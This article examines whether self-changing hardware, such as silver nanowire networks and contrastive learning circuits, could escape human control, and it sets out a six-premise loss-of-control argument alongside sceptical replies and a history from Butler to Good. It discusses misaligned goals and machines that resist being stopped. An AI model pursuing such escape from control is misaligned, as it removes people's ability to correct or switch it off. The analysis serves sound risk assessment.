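# Loss of control over self-improving physical systems

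## Self-improving physical systems and the argument for losing control of them

Loss of control over self-improving physical systems is the hypothetical danger that a machine or material able to change its own structure might come to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that they might be unable to stop or correct it. The worry is older than the digital computer, and people have imagined machines that repair, redesign or copy themselves for more than a century. Most current writing about losing control of machines concerns artificial intelligence (AI) software, which runs on chips whose circuits do not change after manufacture. Some experimental hardware instead learns through changes in its own material.

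A network of nanowires is one example of such hardware. Researchers put a drop of liquid full of very fine wires, most often silver, on an insulating surface, and the wires settle into a tangle that nobody designed. Where two wires cross, the resistance falls as current passes and drifts back afterwards, so the network keeps a trace of recent signals. *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025) reports that this trace lasts from milliseconds to seconds. A strong current can also burn a gap in a wire that a new connection later bridges, which changes the network permanently. Experimenters have used such networks to recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and Braille, and to predict how a series of measurements will continue. In those demonstrations the network mostly transforms the signal, and a separate output layer is trained,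 usually in software, to interpret the result.

None of this is dangerous, and the network lacks many things it would need to become so. It would need a memory that lasts more than a few seconds, because without one it could not pursue a goal for long. It would also need a goal, and a way of acting on the world, such as a motor or a link to other machines. And it would have to survive having its power cut, which is the obvious way to stop it. In silver networks, the connections that grow across junctions tend to dissolve once the voltage is removed.

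Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, asked what such hardware, which imitates features of the brain, might mean for AI that acts against human interests. They judged that the dominance of short-term memory makes long-term self-optimisation less likely. Lasting memory and the ability to control the network's plasticity, its capacity to change with use, would worry them more. A network can reweight, which alters the strength of existing connections, or rewire, which makes and breaks them. In 2023 Rager and Webster knew of no training algorithm that relied on those two processes alone. Caravelli and colleagues have since described experiments in which feedback changes the junctions themselves, so that the network recalls pairings of input and output. In one memory task they describe, feedback turned short-term traces into longer-lasting ones. These results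 narrow the gap, but someone outside the network still supplies the target and the correction.

### Learning, self-organisation and self-change

The nanowire network has several abilities that can occur separately, and how much anyone should worry about a machine depends on which of them it has.

A system learns when its experience changes how it responds in a way that makes it better at some task. In a physical learning system, the material or circuit learns through its own physical changes, without a computer calculating the updates. *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (2024) describes a simple case from the work of Diaz-Alvarez and colleagues, in which a voltage applied between two points of a nanowire network lowered the resistance of the pathways joining them and so linked that input to that output. Caravelli and colleagues use the phrase "physical learning" more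 broadly, for any material whose dynamics people can exploit for learning. Their usage includes the digit-recognising networks, which the stricter definition excludes because the output layer does the learning.

Self-organisation is the formation of structure from local interactions among parts, without a plan that places each part. For example, as brine evaporates, ions settle beside one another and form a regular cube of salt, but the crystal gets no better at anything however long it grows. A trained chip, by contrast, improves without self-organising. Training changes the numbers stored in its memory and improves its answers, but leaves its wiring as the factory made it.

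Self-reconfiguration is a system's changing of its own connections, parts or shape while it runs. A nanowire network in which a wire has just burnt through has reconfigured itself, whether or not it works better afterwards. Self-improvement requires that the change make the system better, either at a task such as sorting parcels or at redesigning itself. Fears of a runaway process are about the second kind, because a machine that gets better at redesigning itself could use each gain to make the next one. The nearest thing in nanowire networks is what neuroscientists call metaplasticity, where a network's past changes affect how it will change next. Caravelli and colleagues report it, but a network can change in a different way without getting better at redesigning itself.

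Finally, self-reproduction means that a system makes another system like itself. A computer virus does this without learning. If the copies vary slightly and some survive better than others, the population can improve over generations even though no member learns, so reproduction is a separate route to self-improvement.

### What it means to lose control

People use "loss of control" loosely. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss it at length seldom establish what control is. On their definition, to be in control is to be able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not going to come about anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it arrives.) They name four requirements:

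- People must be able to set goals and to change them.
- They need a working control loop, which senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes.
- They need what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide and strong enough to match whatever disturbs them. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it.
- The goals of any subordinate people or machines must fit the larger goal well enough.

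If any one of these fails, some control is lost. The loss may be slight or temporary, as when a driver skids on a wet road, recovers and arrives safely.

This definition is about people's control over their own affairs. Most other writers mean something narrower, the loss of human control over the AI system itself, and Chin and colleagues quote several definitions of that kind. Their own framework can express the narrow sense too. Let *f(g, s)* = yes when the means *s* reliably achieves the goal *g*. People are in control of *g* if they have at least one means *s* for which *f(g, s)* = yes. Let *g* be the goal that a certain machine stops or changes course when people have reason to want it to. People have lost control of the machine when no means available to them reliably achieves that goal. Loss of control over a system is therefore a state in which people can no longer stop, correct or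 direct it when they have reason to.

Malfunction and loss of control overlap, but they are different. Chin and colleagues count breakdowns among the causes of lost control, and a truck whose brakes fail is an example. But a broken machine with a working off switch remains under control, and people could in principle lose control of a machine that has no faulty parts.

In cases of misuse, someone is still in control. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery driver who steals the truck and its load. The company has lost control of its deliveries, but the driver is fully in control of the theft. Any claim that control has been lost therefore needs to specify who lost it. When a person directs a self-changing machine to do harm, the problem is serious, but it lies with that person.

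Unpredictability is the easiest of these to mistake for loss of control, especially with this kind of hardware. No two nanowire networks are alike, the timing of their switching is effectively random, and engineers don't usually address the junctions one by one. None of this puts the network beyond control. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, a shepherd controls a flock without steering each sheep. A system can also be predictable but out of control. Nobody can stop a runaway train on a straight track, even though anyone can predict where it will be in a minute.

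### From Butler to Good

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the fear of losing control of self-improving machines to a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. He published it under a pseudonym in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, a few years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared. Butler noted that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and suggested that people were making their own successors. He thought the machines would treat people kindly at first, because they would still need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He then suggested that machines might eventually manage their own reproduction.

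Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) offers a less familiar version of the idea, in which machines have no need to rebel. People keep improving them because they benefit from it, and gradually become dependent through their own choices. Chin and colleagues discuss a related modern idea, in which the economy and the state gradually leave human control. This concern is distinct from the fear of a machine with a bad goal, since it could happen even if no machine ever had one.

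Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later famous as an economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine with a brain of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels moved together, the band between them tightened. This is, at least on paper, a physical learning system in the strict sense, and its rule resembles the way current strengthens a path through nanowires. Marshall also supposed that the machine might make others like itself with small accidental differences, so that natural selection would act on them. He proposed the machine as a model of learning and drew no warning from it. The paper was first published in 1994.

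In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" to English, a scientist gives factory robots more human feelings, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. The humans' only remaining leverage is the secret formula the robots need to make more robots. Among the writers Taylor and Dorin review, only Čapek dealt at any length with human control over machine reproduction. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal touched on a similar question in 1929, when he predicted that people would keep artificial life as a helper and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

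In the 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. The machine follows a written description of itself to build the offspring, then copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. A change in the description passes to later generations, so such machines could evolve as well as multiply. In the same decade, Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He treated control as the use of feedback to steer a system towards a purpose, and in 1960 he warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt, its purpose had better be the one they really want. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could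 design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion, and attached the condition that the first such machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that a self-changing physical system could escape human control and harm its makers.

1. People can build physical systems that learn and change their own structure well enough to matter outside the laboratory.
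2. Such a system can have a goal, meaning an outcome that it brings about across varied circumstances, changing its behaviour when the old behaviour would no longer produce it.
3. The goal can differ from what the makers intended, a condition known as misalignment.
4. The system's changes to itself make the difference hard to find and correct.
5. The system can act on a scale that does serious harm.
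6. The controls that people have placed around it fail.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. Without the first, the system does not exist. A system that learns but has no goal can still break or surprise its owners, though it will not work around their attempts to stop it. If its goal matches what its makers intended, any harm comes from what they wanted. A misaligned system that stays easy to correct is an ordinary engineering problem, and one that can do little damage is a nuisance. If the controls work, people can switch the system off.

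An argument with six premises is weaker than it feels, because doubts about each premise compound. The probability that all six hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. For illustration, someone who gives each step 90 per cent should give the whole argument about 53 per cent, and at 70 per cent a step the figure drops to about 12. Each step has to be judged as if the earlier premises were true, because one premise can make others more likely. Lasting memory, for instance, would make a goal more plausible and might also make unwanted changes harder to undo. A reader who discounts each premise as though the others were false will therefore reach too low a figure. The product also covers only this route to losing control, and excludes others such as the slide into dependence that Butler described.

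Sceptics dispute different premises, but for nanowires the first draws the most criticism. Rager and Webster list several counterarguments to their own concern, including that the hardware is developing too slowly to matter, that experiments do not yet support the live reorganisation they worry about, and that cheap manufacture may prove impossible. They answer that nobody, to their knowledge, has published a proper forecast, and that progress on reorganisation is highly uncertain. These answers justify watching the field but give little reason to expect danger from it soon. In his summary of *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager concludes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from standard hardware, which attracts far more investment. The first premise was no stronger for self-reproducing machinery when Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2018, because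 nobody had built the large self-copying machines that Butler's successors imagined.

Another counterargument is that ordinary computers may be able to simulate such hardware, in which case existing safety research would carry over. This is compatible with all six premises. Rager and Webster reply that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible, and that even a perfect simulation would need new methods of interpretation.

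Doubts about the second premise concern whether the goal belongs to the system or to the people who set it. Chin and colleagues say that people set a thermostat's temperature and that the thermostat does not set its own goals. A sceptic can say the same of a nanowire network and its training signal. This objection does not settle much, because the definition in the second premise depends on what the system does when circumstances change, and a goal that came from outside could satisfy it. The objection does put the burden of proof on anyone who sees purpose in every material that adapts.

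In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Peter Salib (2026) challenges a different step by denying that AI systems would seek to improve themselves. He also warns that rules aimed at scenarios that were never likely waste time and resources. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would lack the motive that is supposed to drive it. The fourth premise would still hold in a weaker form, because a nanowire network changes whenever current passes through it, without needing a motive, and such changes could still make a fault hard to trace.

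In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) supports the fifth premise, although he is skeptical of the larger fear. He thinks catastrophic risk from AI and robotics deserves worry because these machines affect the world physically and are open to "class breaks", his term for a flaw that exposes every device of a kind at once. Both reasons apply even if the machines have no will of their own.

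Schneier sides with the sceptics on the sixth premise. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that people would meet grumpy and annoying machines first, then somewhat hostile ones, long before any truly hostile machine. Schneier therefore expects to see new security risks coming long before they arrive. The reply is that a warning helps only if the milder machines fail in the same way as the dangerous ones would, and if somebody acts on what they see, which Čapek's humans did not do despite plenty of warning. A few writers would drop the premise altogether because they think people never had control of such systems and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues answer that imperfect control still differs from no control, and the argument only requires people to start with imperfect control.

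## Hardware that learns and rewires itself

The first premise is that hardware can learn and change its own structure well enough to matter. Two kinds of device come closest to supporting it. Nanowire networks readily change their own structure but are hard to train on a chosen task. Networks of self-adjusting resistors learn chosen tasks quite well for their size, but they can't change their own wiring.

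### How a nanowire network changes

The wires in a nanowire network usually have a thin insulating coat, often a polymer, which keeps their metal cores slightly apart where they cross. Each crossing therefore has the usual structure of a memristor, with an insulator between two pieces of metal. A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, which is why researchers call these networks self-organising memristive networks.

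Caravelli and colleagues describe how a voltage applied at a crossing connects the two wires. The gap between them is so narrow that the electric field can push silver ions from one wire towards the other. There the ions turn back into metal, and the deposit grows until a filament bridges the gap and the resistance drops. The filament can be so thin that its conductance (the inverse of resistance) rises in fixed steps, each equivalent to adding a resistor of about 12,900 ohms in parallel. Two effects constantly work against the filament. Its surface is large for its volume, which raises its energy, and the junction generates a small voltage of its own, like a battery, that also tends to dissolve the silver. Once the applied voltage stops, these effects dominate and the filament breaks.

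Engineers often reduce all this to one number per junction, *x*, which runs from 0 (no filament) to 1 (a complete one). The resistance then falls in a straight line between its two extremes:

R(x) = R_off − x (R_off − R_on)

*Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (Kasdorf, Simpson-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) simulates several models. In the most basic one, *x* grows in proportion to the current and stays where it is when the current stops. Adding a decay term makes *x* fall back towards 0, as it tends to in silver. Another model has separate short-term and long-term memory.

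Currents have to balance at every point of a circuit, so when one junction's resistance drops, the voltages across the others shift and they begin to change too, including junctions well away from the path that the experimenter is driving. Kasdorf and colleagues recount earlier work in which junctions competed in this way until the current settled into a few highly selective pathways, the arrangement that used the least power. Nobody placed those pathways, so the network organised itself in the ordinary sense. But it has not learned anything useful unless the electrodes are positioned so that a low-resistance path between them represents the solution to a problem.

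The changes described so far are reweighting, which soon fades. Rewiring takes a voltage large enough to burn through a wire. Silver then migrates across the break and may form a filament, much as it does at a junction. Over short times, the mended break probably looks the same from the outside as any other junction, but the circuit around it has changed permanently.

Rewiring is therefore the more natural basis for lasting memory, but it is harder to use. Kasdorf and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely measure the state of a single junction from outside, since every reading mixes the effects of the whole network. They also list the lack of established protocols for getting reproducible responses as an open problem. Engineers will struggle to train a network through rewiring if they can't measure the changes precisely or reproduce them.

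### Training around the material

Most demonstrations, including the digit and Braille recognition mentioned earlier, avoid this difficulty by leaving the network untrained and fitting only a readout. Engineers call this reservoir computing, and the material is the reservoir. To recognise a handwritten digit, for example, experimenters convert the image into a series of voltage pulses and send it into the network. The junctions respond, each in its own way, to the recent pulses. Instruments record the voltages at several electrodes, which gives a list of numbers *r*, and a computer finds a table of weights *W* such that the scores

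y = W r

are highest for the correct digit. If the answer is wrong during training, the computer alters *W* and leaves the wires alone.

The method works because the network's nonlinear response can spread apart patterns that a simple weighted sum could not otherwise separate. A good reservoir also needs fading memory, meaning that its response reflects recent inputs and not distant ones. Nanowire networks have this property, which also makes them unlikely candidates for long-term scheming.

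A nanowire reservoir keeps changing as signals pass through it, unlike the usual software version, whose internal connections stay fixed. It reconfigures itself but doesn't direct its own learning, because nothing steers the changes towards fewer errors. Caravelli and colleagues note that the readout can also be a grid of memristors, so the finished device would not need a computer, though the nanowires would still be untrained.

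Physics-aware training uses the material itself to compute, though an outside computer again does the learning. Wright and colleagues introduced the method, and Rager and Webster report that it got crystals and microphones to classify images and sounds. The physical system receives data and a set of adjustable control signals, then produces an output. The computer uses a digital model of the system to work out how each control signal contributed to the error, through backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks in software. Once the computer has found good settings, people can disconnect it, and the system runs with those settings fixed.

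Rager and Webster expected nanowire networks to become suitable for this kind of training once engineers understood them better. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues object in *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (2023) that such training needs a nearly perfect model of the physical process, because small errors can compound quickly when one nonlinear stage feeds another. Such a model would be hard to build for a nanowire network, because nobody can measure its junctions individually. Where the method does work, what the system has learned is stored in a list of control signals that people can read and replace.

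### A rule that each resistor can follow

For the material to learn on its own, each part needs a rule that uses only what happens at that part's two ends. Menachem Stern, Sam Dillavou, Andrea Liu, Douglas Durian and colleagues, most of them physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, developed such a rule for networks of adjustable resistors. They call the devices contrastive local learning networks because each resistor contrasts two electrical states of the same network.

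In the free state, people apply voltages to the input points and let the output points settle wherever the physics takes them. In the clamped state, they apply the same inputs and also hold the outputs slightly nearer to the target. If *O* is the free output, *L* the target and *η* the size of the nudge, the clamped output is

O_clamped = η L + (1 − η) O

A network of ordinary resistors settles into the voltages that dissipate the least power, given the voltages people impose on it. Pushing the output toward a target value therefore dissipates more power, unless the output was already at the target. If each resistor adjusts itself to reduce that extra power, the network as a whole approaches the target.

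Working out the adjustment looks as though it should need a central calculation, because changing one resistor changes the voltages everywhere. Dillavou and Mishra (2025), in *Physical Reinforcement Learning*, give the short derivation that shows why it does not. The total power is the sum, over all resistors, of each conductance times the square of the voltage drop across it. Since the voltages already sit at the minimum of that sum, a small shift in them makes no difference to it at first order. All that remains is the resistor's own term, and the rule becomes

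change in G = α [(V_free)² − (V_clamped)²]

where *G* is the resistor's conductance, *V* the voltage drop across it in each state, and *α* a step factor that sets how fast it learns. No resistor needs any information about the target or about its neighbours.

The smallest example is a voltage divider, with two resistors in series between 1 V and 0 V and the output where they meet. Both conductances start at 1, so the output is 0.5 V. The target is 0.6 V, and the nudge moves the output halfway there, to 0.55 V. The step factor is 1.

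| | Resistor on the 1 V side | Resistor on the 0 V side |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage drop, free | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Voltage drop, clamped | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Change in conductance | 0.2500 − 0.2025 = +0.0475 | 0.2500 − 0.3025 = −0.0525 |
| New conductance | 1.0475 | 0.9475 |

The output is the upper conductance divided by the sum of the two, 1.0475 / 1.995, or about 0.525 V. Another step, with the clamp now at about 0.563 V, raises it to about 0.544 V. The steps shrink as the error shrinks, and they stop when the ratio of the upper conductance to the lower is 3 to 2, which gives exactly 0.6 V.

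In *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, Dillavou, Stern and colleagues (2021) built this divider with a 5 V supply and changed the target every hundred steps, from 3.75 V to 2.25 V, then to 1 V and back to 2.25 V. The output followed the target each time. Even this two-part learning device kept changing internally after its output had settled. Noise in the comparisons made the two resistances drift, while the ratio between them stayed nearly constant. The rule did not correct the drift because only the ratio affects the output.

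### What the hardware has learned

The rule requires every resistor to compare two states that cannot exist in one circuit at once, so the Pennsylvania group built the network twice. One copy holds the free state, the other holds the clamped state, and a small circuit between each pair of matching resistors compares the two voltage drops and adjusts both resistors together.

Their 2021 network had 16 such pairs. Each resistor could take 128 values, and it moved one notch per step in the direction the rule indicated, regardless of the size of the difference. The group first trained the network to deliver 3 V at three outputs from inputs of 5, 1 and 0 V, and the squared error fell by more than a factor of ten thousand. On a pair of linear equations the error fell more than a hundredfold, but the fit was best at around step 120 and then worsened because of some mixture of noise, sampling error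 and bias in the circuits. The hardest task was to distinguish three species of iris using four measurements of each flower. After training on 30 flowers, the network classified more than 95 per cent of the other 120 correctly, compared with 98 per cent for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

The same 16 pairs then learned seven tasks in succession, with inputs and outputs at different points, without anyone resetting the resistors in between. One task came up three times, and the network solved it each time with a different set of resistances. Dillavou and colleagues had also deliberately biased the resistors' drift upwards, to steer the network away from solutions that draw a lot of power. They could therefore build a preference about *how* to solve a task into the updating circuitry, separately from the task.

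A network of ordinary resistors, however large, can only combine its inputs linearly, so it cannot compute even a function as simple as XOR, which gives one output when its two inputs differ and another when they match. In the 2023 version, Dillavou and colleagues therefore replaced the resistors with transistors. A transistor's conductance depends on the voltage at its gate, which is the adjustable setting. It also depends on the voltages at the transistor's two ends, and this makes the network nonlinear. A capacitor beside each pair of transistors stores the gate voltage, and the learning circuit continuously charges or drains the capacitor.

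With 32 of these pairs, the network learned XOR in about five seconds and learned to fit a curve through eight points in about four. These times exclude switching between examples, which roughly doubled them. When fitting the curve, the network corrected the average height first, then the slope, then the bend, and it followed the same order on 29 variations of the task. Software neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

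The network uses far less power once trained than it does during training. The trained network settles on an answer in about a microsecond and spends 10 to 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in each transistor pair's section. Dillavou and colleagues calculated that figure from measured voltages and conductances and call it a lower bound for the prototype. During learning, the circuitry draws about 100 milliwatts per pair, or roughly 3 watts for all 32, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. People can switch the learning circuitry off after training, but the capacitors that then store the gate voltages hold them poorly over time, so these networks have a memory problem, as silver nanowires do for a different reason. The group expects later versions to need digital storage.

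Imperfect components also interfere with training. Many combinations of gate voltages give the same output, and slight biases in the updating circuits shift the voltages among these combinations until, after a second or more of training, many are at their minimum or maximum. The network still finds solutions, but the bias keeps its error from falling below a certain level. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) uses a modified learning rule that is less sensitive to such imperfections, again on a network of 32 elements.

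### How far the networks have grown

In 2021 the Pennsylvania group predicted that a laboratory network of only 500 elements would run faster than a computer simulation of itself. In 2023 they estimated that an established chip-making process could fit about ten million elements into about 10 square millimetres. But the largest nonlinear network demonstrated in hardware still has 32 transistor elements, according to *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

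Their own networks are much larger but exist only in a circuit simulator. One with 147 transistors learned to tell which radar returns from the upper atmosphere show structure, and classified 69 of 71 test cases correctly. Another, with 1,247 transistors, read 353 of 360 small images of handwritten digits correctly (98.06 per cent), where linear methods reach about 96 per cent. The largest, with 13,664 transistors, learned to continue short sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens. At a cautious setting, every sentence it generated was grammatical by the rules of its training text, and 57.2 per cent did not appear in that text. Its inputs were numerical codes for words, taken from an existing language model called SciBERT, so some of the information about which words resemble each other came from software.

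These simulations deserve some weight because they use a manufacturer's model of a real transistor. The digit network also still scored 96.9 per cent when Pandey and colleagues added noise and mismatched components to it. This suggests that imperfect parts need not stop a larger network from learning.

However, the reported network sizes are only limited evidence of how well the rule scales. In the digit and language networks, every transistor connects an input directly to an output, with no intermediate points. People fix the input voltages, so each output depends only on the transistors attached to it, and the network amounts to many small, separate circuits. These networks therefore don't test the hard part of learning in a deep network, which is getting a correction at the output to reach elements several steps away. The radar network has five intermediate points, but the average gate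 voltage of the transistors leading to them moved by only 4.7 millivolts during training, compared with 546 millivolts for those running straight from input to output. Whether large networks can learn through many intermediate points remains mostly untested, even in simulation.

The case for the first premise therefore rests on a forecast. In its favour, these circuits use standard parts that chip factories could make small, and the elements update themselves in parallel, so a training step need not take longer as the network grows. But the published hardware went from 16 elements in 2021 to 32 in 2023 and has stayed there. The main obstacle could be a lack of people and money, in which case progress might come quickly once somebody pays for a chip. It could also be a problem with noise or depth that only shows up when somebody builds one.

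### Learning from reward

All of these networks learn from examples with known answers, which limits how far they could act without supervision. In reinforcement learning, a system instead tries actions and adjusts according to the reward that follows, so it can find a strategy that its makers never worked out. This is the most important form of learning for a machine that moves around and does things.

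Dillavou and Mishra adapted the contrastive rule to it, in simulation. Their simulated network takes the current state of its surroundings as a pattern of input voltages, and each of its four outputs is a score for one possible action. The system usually takes the action with the highest score. It then receives a reward *R*, its surroundings move to a new state, and it computes a new target for the score of the action it took:

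target = R + 0.5 × (highest score in the new state − average score in the new state)

Suppose the reward is 0.1 and the scores in the new state are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The highest score is 0.4 and the average is 0.3, so the target is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. In the clamped state, the output for the chosen action moves a tenth of the way towards that target, while the other three outputs stay the same. The method is a version of Q-learning, which values an action by its immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the rewards that can follow. Dillavou and Mishra added the step of subtracting the average, which gives a small network more flexibility.

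They tried it on two toy problems. In one, the network chose one of four actions in each of four states, which allows 256 strategies. It came close to the best strategy in all ten trials of 100,000 steps, and ended on the best one in eight. In the other, a simulated network of 44 elements had to find its way to a corner of a three-by-three grid, and in eight of ten trials it learned an optimal route from every square.

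The work showed in simulation that the contrastive rule can support learning from reward on very small problems. Dillavou and Mishra propose, but have not built, a physical network that learns from its physical surroundings with no digital processing. They acknowledge that the simulation did some jobs outside the network. It compared the four scores and picked the highest, occasionally choosing at random instead so that the system would try new actions. It also stored the previous state and applied it again, because the reward arrives after the surroundings have changed, and the network can update its score for a state only while that state is at its inputs. More powerful methods replay long stretches of past experience, which would take extensive control hardware. A future network could perhaps learn to do these jobs itself, but Dillavou and Mishra point out that it would then have to learn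 the learning algorithm before it could succeed at the task.

### Whether reweighting and rewiring are enough

In 2023, Rager and Webster wrote that they knew of no training algorithm that relied on reweighting and rewiring alone. Whether that is still true depends on which of the two processes one means.

This is no longer true of reweighting. In the feedback experiments that Caravelli and colleagues review, researchers compare a nanowire network's output with a target and then apply corrective voltages or switch electrodes, without fitting a readout. One experiment uses the n-back test, a memory exercise from psychology in which the network has to match the current item with one from several steps earlier. Kasdorf and colleagues credit that work to Loeffler and colleagues and say it included tests of both supervised and reinforcement learning. The correction comes from outside the network,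 as it does in almost any training, so this should count as a method that relies on reweighting alone.

This counterexample is limited, though, because Caravelli and colleagues still list as an open question how many states such a network can learn or store. Kasdorf and colleagues also mention nanowire networks that learn to classify handwritten digits as the data arrive. These would be a much stronger counterexample if the nanowires themselves did the learning, but Caravelli and colleagues treat digit classification with nanowires as reservoir computing, where the learning happens in the readout.

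For rewiring, Rager and Webster's statement seems to hold. Researchers can break and reconnect wires, and Caravelli and colleagues suggest that the lasting changes could help store knowledge, but neither review describes a method that uses those breaks to teach a network a task. The contrastive networks don't provide one either, because their connections never move. They show that training through conductance alone was possible by 2021 in systems not made of nanowires, but only with a purpose-built circuit beside every resistor to adjust it.

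### What people still supply

These devices all depend on people for their parts. A nanowire network can rearrange its silver but cannot obtain more, and the Pennsylvania networks consist of off-the-shelf components that somebody wired together. Neither kind can learn without an outside power supply.

People also choose the task and provide the training signal. In the worked example, somebody picked 0.6 V and held the output at 0.55 V. A larger network still needs a supervisor, but the job need not be harder, because the supervisor still only has to set the voltages at the inputs and outputs. Even in the simulated reward-driven network, Dillavou and Mishra wrote the table of rewards. It is a separate question whether a network has a goal of its own if it keeps returning its output to a target somebody else chose. A system could in principle depend on people for all these things and still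 pursue the wrong outcome.

The transistor network also depends on its supervisor to turn learning on and off, using a single switch for the whole device. This switch is the supervisor's only direct connection to the individual elements. When it is off, the network still responds to its inputs but does not change. Nanowire networks have no such switch, because the current that carries a signal through the network also alters it.

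## What it takes for a physical system to have a goal

The second premise is that a self-changing physical system can have a goal, meaning an outcome that it will change its behaviour to reach. The Pennsylvania resistor networks are usually described in terms that sound purposeful, such as the current finding the pattern that wastes least power or the network working towards a target voltage. These descriptions are not enough to show that the networks have a goal in this sense.

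### What physics minimises and what people reward

Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian (2023), in *The Physical Effects of Learning*, describe learning in a physical network as minimising two quantities. One is physical, such as the power that an electrical network dissipates or the elastic energy in a mesh of springs. The voltages, or the positions of the joints, settle where this quantity is lowest, whether or not anyone has trained the network. The other is the training loss, such as the squared gap between the output and the training target. The conductances or spring stiffnesses change more slowly, in a way that reduces this loss.

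The voltage divider from the last section shows how little the two have to do with each other. With both conductances at 1, an output of *V* volts dissipates

(1 − V)² + V²

which is lowest at 0.5 V. Training towards 0.6 V might leave the conductances at 1.2 and 0.8. The power is then

1.2 (1 − V)² + 0.8 V²

and this is lowest at 0.6 V. The circuit minimised power before training and it minimises power afterwards, so least power cannot explain why the output is now 0.6 V. Somebody picked that number.

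The resistors' rule does not include the learning cost either. *Learning without neurons in physical systems* (2022) points out that a system following a well-chosen local rule can minimise a cost function even though the rule does not explicitly contain one.

Training physically changes a network in ways that can be detected. Stern and colleagues, working with weak inputs and networks that respond linearly, found that a trained network becomes softer, meaning that it responds more to random pushes, and that its responses line up with the task. An observer could in principle examine such a network and work out whether it had been trained, and for what. This would be useful for inspection, but a training target isn't evidence that the network has a goal, just as the cuts on a key show which lock it fits without showing that the key is trying to open it.

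### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by asking how an observer can predict what a system will do. The observer can take the physical stance and work from the system's make-up and the laws of physics, or take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires explain what it does. On this view, a system counts as having a goal when the intentional stance predicts its behavior well and saves the observer a good deal of work.

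*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go is much simpler to describe by its goal, because a mechanical description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it is playing to win" is one short sentence.

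Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. If the system is a device, something like a table of reactions produces its behaviour. If it is an agent, it picks actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts from even odds, watches a stretch of behaviour *b*, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) / [P(b | agent) + P(b | device)]

Each of the two hypotheses is an average over many specific versions, so one that could have fitted almost any behaviour gains little support from fitting this one.

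One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead; under the agent hypothesis, it heads for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. A straight run to a balloon favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. A 66-step route to a balloon that could have been reached in 36 favoured it by nearly 100,000 to one, because the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighed the wasted steps.

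These numbers are large, but they describe the triangle's path, not what produced it. The experimenters could steer the triangle themselves, in which case any goal was theirs. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which goals and devices the observer thought to include. If the observer allows every possible program as a device, adding an interpreter of fixed length turns any agent into a device, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this result.

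### Goals as a response to changed consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that such a method considers only what a system actually does. Someone who judges by results might take a rock for an agent because it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe and stop the water, even though the rock would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

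Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left, provided it can find out about the change, for instance over repeated trials.

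The same kind of experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting its position. If its choices still changed whenever the cheese moved, the mouse would be responding to the cheese for some reason other than a chance of getting it, and its choices would not count as decisions under the test.

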